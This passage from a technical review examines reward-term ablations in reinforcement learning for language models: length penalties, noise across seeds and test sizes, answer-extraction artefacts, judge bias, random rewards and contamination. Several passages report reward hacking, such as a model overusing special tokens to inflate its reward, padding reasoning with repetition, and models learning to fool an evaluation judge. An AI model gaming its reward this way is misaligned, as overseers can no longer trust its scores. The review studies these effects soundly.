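Leaving out the 4,000-token limit raised AIME accuracy by 8.5 points and made responses nearly four times as long. On MATH500, the same change also quadrupled the length but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Most of the extra tokens on MATH500, the easier test, were therefore unnecessary, while at least some of those on AIME were useful. Each result appears to come from a single run, but Liu and colleagues also measured losses in the same direction as the drop in AIME accuracy under the limit.

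The relative penalty applies only to right answers and grows as a response exceeds the group's average length. It preserved AIME accuracy but lowered MATH500 accuracy by 11 points at a weight of 0.01 and 27 points at 0.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems. A fixed limit has the reverse effect. The MATH500 drop fits how a penalty applied only to right answers acts on problems that the policy usually solves. Even a weight of 0.01 can have a large effect on those problems, because the weight cancels out when every answer in a group is right.

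Conditioning can't be the full explanation, though, because the method in the last row also favors shorter right answers and lost no accuracy. It sets

reward = task reward / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

where α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a right answer of average length keeps half its reward, and one twice as long keeps a third. A wrong answer has no reward to lose. If the task reward is a graded score instead, length counts for more when the response is better. The team also adjusts α so that the penalty doesn't turn the advantages of typical good responses negative.

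This method beat training on correctness alone by 3.0 points on AIME, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems. The result is therefore better evidence that shortening responses need not reduce accuracy than that it improves accuracy. By contrast, simply adding a length term lowered the task reward at every weight the team tried, because the policy shortened its responses so quickly. Another published penalty, which also penalizes long wrong answers, made training collapse.

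*ExpThink* (2026) varies the reward for answers that are correct but too long. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, setting this reward to 0 reduced accuracy to 7.92% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH500, far below the untrained model. A long correct answer then earned no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. A reward of 0.3 recovered some of the lost accuracy. Raising the reward from the chosen value of 0.5 to 0.7 added 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks, but it lowered one by 2.9 points and made responses over 50% longer.

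This sweep had much clearer effects than the unconditioned one in the 4,000-token experiments, probably because it directly changes the reward for correct answers. The weight of an unconditioned length reward mostly changes the reward for short responses, whether or not they are correct. Changing how advantages were normalized affected length more than weakening the penalty did. *ExpThink* normally divides advantages by the number of correct answers in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation instead made responses 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, with similar accuracy.

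How a penalty is spread within a response can matter too. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalties on reasoning steps. Training without an explicit penalty gave strong accuracy but the longest reasoning. A fixed penalty for every step severely lowered accuracy on hard tests such as AIME, probably because it discouraged the extra steps those problems need. Dividing a set total penalty evenly among the steps avoided this drop and gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. The paper's own method, which penalizes some steps more than others, matched that accuracy and reduced the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486.

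### When another reward encourages length

In the mathematics experiments, models wrote at length because long reasoning helped them find answers. A reward can also encourage length more directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* combines a check of multiple-choice answers about sound recordings with a rubric for the reasoning and a length penalty. The weights are 0.9 for a right answer, 0.1 for format and 0.5 for the rubric, and the length term adds

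0.15 × (1 − tokens of reasoning / 256)

About 170 extra tokens therefore lower the reward by 0.1. Meeting a criterion worth a fifth of the rubric adds 0.1, so it raises the total reward only if it takes fewer than about 170 tokens. The length term can't make a short wrong answer score higher than a right one with the same rubric and format scores, because the 1,024-token response limit caps the length penalty at about 0.6.

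During 400 steps of training on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, average response length stayed stable under the full reward and grew steeply without the length penalty. The study calls this growth unbounded, although responses couldn't exceed 1,024 tokens. With only the correctness and format rewards, average length fell almost to zero.

The run that collapsed lacked both the rubric and the length penalty, so it doesn't show the effect of removing either one alone. The missing penalty is an unlikely cause, since removing a penalty on length shouldn't make responses shorter. The missing rubric is more plausible, because without it a right choice earned full credit with no reasoning behind it. This is much like the number puzzle of Alam and Rastogi, where the model also stopped writing out its work. A run with correctness and the length penalty but no rubric would help separate the two effects, but the study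 doesn't include one.

The large differences in length came with small differences in accuracy. The next table shows the results of removing the length penalty and of varying its weight. Every row except the last includes the rubric.

| Weight of length penalty | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 0.10 | 77.7 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
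| 0.15 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.20 | 77.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| No rubric and no penalty | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The first two tests have 1,000 questions each and the third has 5,000, so chance could explain drops of this size. A weight of 0.05 did slightly worse than no penalty on two of the three tests, which doesn't fit the study's explanation that accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.15 because lower weights control length too little and higher weights compress too much. The evidence that the penalty controls length is much stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

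Although its responses shrank to almost nothing, the model trained on correctness and format alone scored 10 points higher on MMAU than the untrained model, which scored 65.2%. The full method gained 12.8 points. On MMSU, training on correctness and format alone produced about half of the full method's gain.

*ATLAS* (2026) trains a model to reason about images, with a reward for using special tokens that support visual reasoning and penalties for excess length and for overusing those tokens. Removing the length penalty made sequences 43.8% longer and slightly lowered accuracy on the BLINK benchmark. When the overuse penalty was removed instead, the model inflated its reward by writing up to 18.7 special tokens per sequence, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 47.0%. The overuse penalty mattered more here because it targeted the behavior that the token reward encouraged.

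Some developers reward length on purpose, to make a model explore more possibilities before it answers. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) pairs a length reward with a redundancy penalty and tests each alone. The length reward alone increased the number of distinct ideas in a response, but the model also padded its reasoning with repetition. When only the redundancy penalty was used, repetition stayed low but so did response length. A repetition term had failed to prevent padding in Pradipta's runs, so this approach seems to depend on how strong the penalty is.

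The evidence is thinner for judge-scored writing. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on human preferences with their multiplicative length penalty, the model earned about the same reward as it did under GRPO without a length term, and used considerably fewer tokens. They report that responses grew moderately at first and became shorter later in training. However, similar reward doesn't establish similar quality, because reward models can score long answers higher for their length alone. In the medical rubric experiments, where separate criteria measured quality, shortening the answers recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness.

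## How much of a reported difference could be noise or a measurement artefact?

Many of the differences in these ablations are only one to three points. Two models can differ by that much even when the reward terms had no effect, because a test has a limited number of questions, a model gives different answers when sampled again, and training twice on the same reward produces two different models. Other differences are large and repeatable but come from the program or judge that scores the answers.

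### How precise is a score on 500 questions?

A benchmark is a small sample of the questions a developer cares about. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. If two such models are tested on separate questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of at least about two standard errors, or 6 points here.

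Scores on smaller tests can be far off. Verma at first compared checkpoints of his search agent on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions in that small test, but 55.6% on 500 questions.

Most ablations give both models the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. In this invented example, 500 questions divide as follows.

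| | Ablated model right | Ablated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-reward model right | 265 | 45 |
| Full-reward model wrong | 25 | 165 |

The full-reward model scores 62% on the 500 questions and the ablated model 58%. The full-reward model alone is right on 45 questions, and the ablated model alone on 25. Only these 70 questions affect the difference, and its standard error is √(45 + 25 − 20²/500) / 500, or 1.7 points. The 4-point gap is therefore 2.4 standard errors, but it would be only 1.3 if the two scores were treated as independent. Pairing the results by question reduces the standard error because a hard question lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels in the subtraction. Readers can't do this calculation from the two accuracies alone, because they also need the counts of 45 and 25.

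However, pairing treats the two trained models as fixed. It can show that one model would do better on more questions of the same kind, but not that one reward is better than the other. Training again on the full reward with a different seed (the number that sets random choices, such as the order of the problems) would also produce a model that disagrees with the first on many questions. If seeds move each model's true accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the 4-point gap rises from 1.7 to 2.2. If they move it by 4 points, the standard error rises to 5.9, and the gap could easily be noise.

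### Sampling the answers again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling the answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. For a test this small, they recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the standard deviation between evaluations was 4.8 points on AIME and 0.3 on MATH500. Averaging ten evaluations reduces the sampling error on AIME to about 1.5 points. But the test has only 30 questions, and another model might do better on a different 30.

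Several published gains disappeared under repeated evaluation. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests for three models they trained from this DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. In the new evaluation, the three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Another model, DeepScaleR, still showed a clear improvement, scoring 37.0%, and training from base models also produced significant gains.

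Test settings can introduce larger errors than sampling does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and that accuracy depends heavily on the maximum response length. A low maximum would therefore favor a model trained with a length penalty, because it would cut off more answers from a model trained without one. In one of Verma's comparisons, a trained 14-billion-parameter model was 16.7 points ahead of its baseline when it always chose the most probable token, but 23.6 points behind when the test allowed extended reasoning.

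### Training again with another seed

Variation between training seeds was a problem in reinforcement learning before researchers used the method on language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing average scores from five runs per Atari game would have shown a false improvement more than half the time.

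*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) repeats a reward ablation with three seeds. The rewards are an exact match with the reference answer, partial credit for word overlap (F1), and F1 plus a format term. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with another variant, VEPO. The table gives the difference in points for each of three seeds.

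| Comparison | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 plus format, minus F1 alone | Test score | +0.9 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Credit for rare solutions, minus GRPO | One attempt | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Credit for rare solutions, minus GRPO | Any of 256 attempts | +3.4 | +4.4 | +2.3 |
| VEPO minus GRPO, 1.5B model | Average of 32 attempts | +2.1 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| VEPO minus GRPO, 7B model | Average of 32 attempts | +2.3 | +2.4 | +1.9 |

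With one run per reward, the format term would have seemed to help by 0.9 points or harm by 1.0, depending on the seed. The main experiment in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* happened to use the seed with the one-point gain on single attempts. A small difference can be convincing if it repeats, as VEPO's gain of about 2 points does in all six pairs of runs. Using the same seeds for both methods probably helped, because the differences between them vary less than their separate scores do.

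Three seeds can still leave a ranking uncertain. In the search-agent study, exact match ranked last with every seed when the runs were compared after equal training. If the choice among the three rewards made no difference, the same reward would still come last with all three seeds with probability 1/9. The probability would be 1/27 for a reward named in advance, but nobody had named exact match in advance. When the study instead compared the runs at each seed's own training length, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds.

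The seed effect varies between projects. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write programs, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter models. *SD-Search* (2026) reports 0.8 points over five seeds for a search agent. Its method beat the comparison method by 2.4 points on average and was ahead with every seed.

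*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is a warning against assuming that the effect is always this small. Three fine-tuning runs with identical settings scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. If one run in three really fails like this, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by about 8 points in four pairs out of nine. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. (This was not shown to be a reinforcement learning run, though Pradipta's four-term runs split in a similar way.)

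*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared two rewards for a model that decides when to speak in a group conversation. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other also gave correct decisions a bonus that depended on the model's written reasoning. The models scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a version of F1, compared with 0.536 before training. Repeating the training with the same reward but different seeds produced differences at least as large as these gaps, so Mendi and Bent treat the three results as indistinguishable.

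Verma gives a formula for the number of runs that each reward needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ when the standard deviation between seeds is σ, it is

runs per reward = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. If σ is 1 point, four runs are enough to detect a difference of 2 points, though the formula is somewhat optimistic for so few runs. Variation between checkpoints of a single run doesn't measure σ. Without a measured σ, single runs give little support for a fine ranking of weights, such as Zhang and colleagues' ranking of rubric weights.

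### Checkpoint choice and tuning

Researchers often test several checkpoints from a run and report the best score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2.2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.4 points better than it is, on average. The real bias is usually smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes. Reporting the best checkpoint for both rewards doesn't fully remove the bias from the comparison, since a run with more checkpoints or a less stable score is more likely to produce a high score by luck. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

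The size of a reported difference can also depend on when training stops. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on mathematics for one epoch (one pass through the data) scored 7.3% on a programming test when the training reward was an answer check and 73.2% when it came from a reward model. The study attributes these early differences mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. From the fifth epoch onwards, programming scores were similar across most of the runs.

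Tuning can favor the full reward. Developers usually choose the learning rate, response length limit and number of training steps for the full mixture, then remove a term without retuning, so the settings may suit only the full mixture. For example, a length limit that works well with a length penalty may cut off many answers once the penalty is removed, and the resulting loss of accuracy would look like a benefit of the penalty.

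A comparison is fairer when each reward is tuned with equal effort. *The Illusion of Diversity* does this for a control that keeps most of VEPO but whose weights don't depend on a response's probability. The control still scored 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than VEPO in all six paired runs, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the difference.

### When answer extraction looks like reasoning

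A program that checks answers first has to find the final answer in the response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that tested mathematics checkers on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers, depending on their configuration. Training with more seeds wouldn't remove this kind of error, because the same checker would repeat it in every run.

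Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of an apparent gain can come from answer extraction. Lyu took models that other teams, including Zeng and colleagues, had trained on mathematics, and gave them and their untrained versions multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Lyu then scored the same responses twice, first with extractors from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer, and then with a single fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text.

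On 500 science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points from training when scored by an extractor that accepts only boxed answers. When the same responses were scored by a corrected extractor that also accepts unboxed answers, the gain was 9.8 points. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference the format gain. It arose because the untrained model often stated the right answer in a sentence, while the trained model put it in a box.

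The study's headline figure combines 46 comparisons, each with one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor:

format share = sum of format gains / sum of reported gains = 82%

The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points when measured with the fixed extractor, so about 82% of it disappeared. This share is the total lost gain divided by the total reported gain, which keeps comparisons with tiny gains from dominating it. Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain and enough answers that the fixed extractor could read. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. The share was 77% when language models, instead of the fixed extractor, read a sample of the responses. The 46 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse responses from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

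The share was much lower in some cases. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, it was 2.1%, because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. It was 56% with a public extractor that also looks for letters in the text. In a pilot test, a different prompt reduced it from more than 85% to 31% for one pair of models on one benchmark. Lyu didn't reproduce any published evaluation, so readers can't use the 82% to correct published scores.

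On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, extractors that accept only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting, because both models boxed nearly every answer they gave. This agrees with the one-example study's results on MATH500.

Lyu compared trained models with untrained ones rather than removing reward terms, but the same method would work for an ablation. If removing the format term lowers accuracy when the extractor accepts only boxed answers, but not when it also searches the rest of the text, the term taught the model how to present its answers. Researchers can check this on saved responses without further training.

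### The same extractor as reward and measure

In a small open experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained once per reward on 100 GSM8K problems and tested on 50. A format-only reward raised the share of responses with the required answer tags from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had dropped to 0.060 after 20 steps and never recovered, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall, though another training seed might give a different result. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, both scores rose.

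The experiment also checked three ways of extracting an answer against a judge model's reading of 500 responses. Taking the last number in the response agreed best, with an F1 of 0.938. Accepting the right number anywhere in the response scored 0.813, and reading only the answer tags scored 0.473, mainly because many responses had no tags.

Each extractor then served as the training reward. The judge measured the accuracy of the finished models when they always chose the most probable token.

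| Extractor used as the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 |
| Last number | 0.320 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.460 |
| Answer tags only | 0.480 |

The most faithful extractor produced the worst model, but this is weak evidence that faithful extractors make poor rewards. The gap between 0.460 and 0.320 is seven questions out of 50, or about 1.4 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. When the models sampled their answers instead, the one trained on answer tags did worst.

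The tag-only run is a clearer example of how better formatting can look like better reasoning. Its score under its own extractor rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but the share of responses with tags also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890, so accuracy among tagged responses rose only from 24% to 30%.

### When the training judge also grades the result

A judge that supplied the rubric reward is a biased grader of the finished model. Suppose two models each meet 40% of the criteria. For the model trained without the rubric reward, the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the unmet criteria. For the model trained with it, the judge wrongly accepts 25%, because training has reinforced whatever the judge mistakes for success. The scores are then 46% and 55%, so the rubric reward seems to add 9 points even though both models meet the same share of criteria.

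An independent panel removes the part of this bias that comes from errors specific to the training judge, but it helps less if the panel makes the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were so similar. In another study they cite, models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

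Changing the judges also doesn't correct a rubric that leaves something out, as the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues showed.

### What an ablation should report

Gupta and Joshi and Lyu both recommend reporting practices that would expose many of these errors. A ranking of reward terms needs at least the following information.

- **Training runs:** the score of every run, including collapsed ones, with the same seeds for each reward where possible.
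- **Test precision:** the number of questions, the number of sampled answers per question, and how many questions only one of the two models got right.
- **Checkpoints:** the final score as well as the best, and which questions the researchers used to choose the best.
- **Settings:** the full reward formula with any gates, the response limits in training and testing, and what the researchers retuned after removing a term.
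- **Extraction:** the extractor's name, how often it finds an answer for each model, and the scores from a second extractor on the same responses.
- **Judges:** which judge and rubric supplied the reward, which graded the result, and how often the training judge wrongly accepts or rejects responses at the start and end of training.
- **Baselines:** results for the untrained model, a random reward and a format-only reward, including on a test newer than the model, which it can't have seen in pretraining.

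## Do the results hold for other models and other task mixes?

Researchers ran most of these ablations on Qwen models, usually on one kind of task at a time, and both choices affect the results. A reward that raises one model's accuracy can leave another's unchanged or lower it. A reward component's influence also depends on how many training prompts produce responses that it scores differently.

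### Random rewards on ten models

A random reward produced the sharpest contrast between model families. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on mathematics with GRPO. (Llama comes from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data.) They compared five rewards, each either 1 or 0. The first was 1 if the answer matched the reference. The majority reward was 1 if the answer matched the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts. The incorrect reward used only problems on which that most common answer was wrong, and was 1 if the model gave it. The format reward was 1 for any response with something in the answer box, and the random reward was set by a coin toss.

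Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500. The table shows its gains in points.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The random reward, a coin toss, produced nearly three quarters as much gain as checking answers. The format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the random reward after 150 training steps but 7.6 points behind after 300. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, checking answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

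Model families other than Qwen responded differently. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward checked answers. The Llama models mostly gained little from the random and incorrect rewards or got worse. Shao, Li and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' training on a single problem, which had worked very well. It again raised the Qwen models' scores but, with few exceptions, did not help the others.

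Model families also differ in how well they tolerate a partly wrong reward. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 when trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. An ablation run only on Qwen could therefore make an accurate correctness term look less necessary than it is. Xin and colleagues' format-only runs mostly fit this pattern. The format reward recovered more of the correctness gain on Qwen models than on the Llama model or Mathstral, though DeepSeek-Math was an exception.

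### Habits the model already had

Shao, Li and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to a tendency to write Python code while reasoning. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out the predicted output. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH500 contained Python. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

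Experiments that changed the habit directly support this account. Forcing responses to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team gave the format reward only to responses without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. But the incorrect-answer reward worked as well on MATH500 with this restriction as without it, so code can't be the only useful habit. Less repetition may be another, and it probably also explains much of the gain from format-only training.

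An instruction-trained OLMo model wrote code in 98.0% of its responses, though it was less accurate with code (21.0%) than without it (40.0%). The format reward alone lowered its accuracy, but combining that reward with the same ban on Python raised it by 8.9 points. A failure on a different model family may therefore mean that the reward strengthened a habit that hurts accuracy, and a small change to the reward can reverse the failure.

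### Does the cap on updates strengthen habits?

It is unclear why random rewards would strengthen any behavior. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so when rewards are random, the average advantage of every kind of response is zero. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which caps how far the policy can move in one update. With a typical setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. This lets a token with probability 0.5 gain 0.1, but one with probability 0.01 gain only 0.002, so the cap leaves more room to reinforce what the model already tends to write. In the original experiments, accuracy and code use rose with the cap in place. The team removed the cap's effect in three ways,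 and none of these runs showed the same rise within 650 steps. With other seeds, however, runs without the cap sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and similar settings. Their runs without the cap often improved, and some runs with it declined. The cap applied to at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the cap. The cap made the model's output more predictable, but more predictable output wasn't always more accurate.

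The results vary too much with the seed to establish how much the cap helps on average. Models did improve without the cap, but it may be necessary to sustain the improvement. Without it, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models' training data was contaminated with test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and measured how often the models reproduced the remaining text exactly. The table gives the results in percent.

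| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before. The small gains from random rewards on AIME 2025 fit this explanation too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

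Wu and colleagues randomly generated long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the gains from random rewards come from contamination, not from Qwen's mathematical ability.

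This conclusion is too strong, because calculating a ten-step expression to several decimal places is a different task from solving a competition problem, and habits that help with one may not help with the other. Contamination also explains why the model could produce the answers, but not why it often failed to do so before training. The prompt was part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, sharply lowered the scores of its base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without the template.

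When Wang and colleagues put a worked solution in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on MATH500 without any training than it did after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat this kind of improvement, which requires no training.

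### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how strong each model is relative to the training problems. Shao, Li and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models got worse under random rewards, but the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved. So did QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, when trained on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, although it may also have seen the test problems, which suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce the gain. The Llama result doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH500 in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1.

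Their theory measures how much of the advantage owed to right answers is lost when rewards are random. If n of the G rollouts in a group are right, the expected loss is

n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards damage strong models less and that these models are therefore more likely to improve. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are right. However many answers are right, the expected loss equals the advantage that a correct reward would have given, so random rewards give right answers no advantage on average. The theory can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, as they observed, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

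### Two checkpoints trained on the same responses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the model from the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of its main pretraining on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text. The later one had trained on about 0.1% more, 5 billion tokens from a curated mixture aimed at particular tasks.

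The team generated responses to synthetic arithmetic problems with each checkpoint and assigned rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, using the same rewards for both, and ran each combination 16 times. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in points.

| Responses from | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
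| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of responses. Random rewards reinforced the same number of right answers in both models, so that number can't explain the difference. Both models also gained more from the later checkpoint's responses, so response quality seems to matter too.

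The averages hide large differences between runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The comparison in the last two rows is better evidence, because the later checkpoint still gained about 12 points on average without its best run, compared with about 2 for the earlier one.

Since the problems were synthetic, the model can't have memorized them, though it may have been trained on similar ones. The later checkpoint also started out more accurate. The experiment therefore rules out the responses as the full explanation but doesn't identify which property of the later model made the difference.

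Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns from its own fresh responses, on checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's development. Very early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, correct and random rewards each added about half a point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. At the later checkpoint from the table, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across 12 checkpoints from the second stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

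Replacing the correctness term with a coin toss would therefore leave the final score unchanged at the first of these checkpoints and lower it by 75 points at the second, even though the models have the same family, architecture and size. A small drop also does not always mean that the model can do without the term, since at the first checkpoint it learned nothing from either reward.

In another experiment with random rewards, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model probably learned to follow the instruction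 more reliably, which resembles the effect of a format reward. The researchers concede that the mechanism could be this superficial.

### Does size change the result?

Larger models usually start out more accurate and may have been trained differently, so a fair way to test the effect of size is to repeat one ablation on models from the same family. Four of the earlier experiments allow at least a rough comparison of this kind. The table gives the effect on accuracy in points.

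| Ablation | Models | Effect, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness replaced by format (Xin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B, 7B and 72B | −2.1, −1.4, −1.9 |
| Rubric removed from a search agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3, 4B and 30B | −7.9, −6.0 |
| Format term added to a search agent (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 base, 3B, 7B and 14B | +7.8, +3.7, +0.5 |
| Training with a length term, AIME 2024 (Liu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B and 7B | −6.7, −5.2 |

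The first, second and fourth rows show little change with size. In the first row, format produced a smaller share of the correctness gain at 72 billion parameters, but only because the total gain was half as large. The 72-billion-parameter model is the only one in the table above 30 billion, so the other three rows provide no evidence about larger models.

Only the format term shows a clear trend with model size. It helped larger base models less, perhaps because they could already produce working search queries. The figures behind this trend average the results of two training algorithms, and the 7-billion-parameter runs gave format twice the weight. The trend doesn't extend to instruction-tuned models of the same three sizes, where the average effects were −0.4, −1.7 and +2.4.

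Random rewards also seem to help small models less. Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on AMC. They suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that random rewards can bring out. But the small model also started 13 points lower on MATH500, so size may matter only because it affects starting ability.

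Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied model size and starting ability separately in a toy task that rewarded a response only if it contained a particular film quotation. They trained four Qwen models as released, and again after fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely. The table shows the probability of the quotation in percent.

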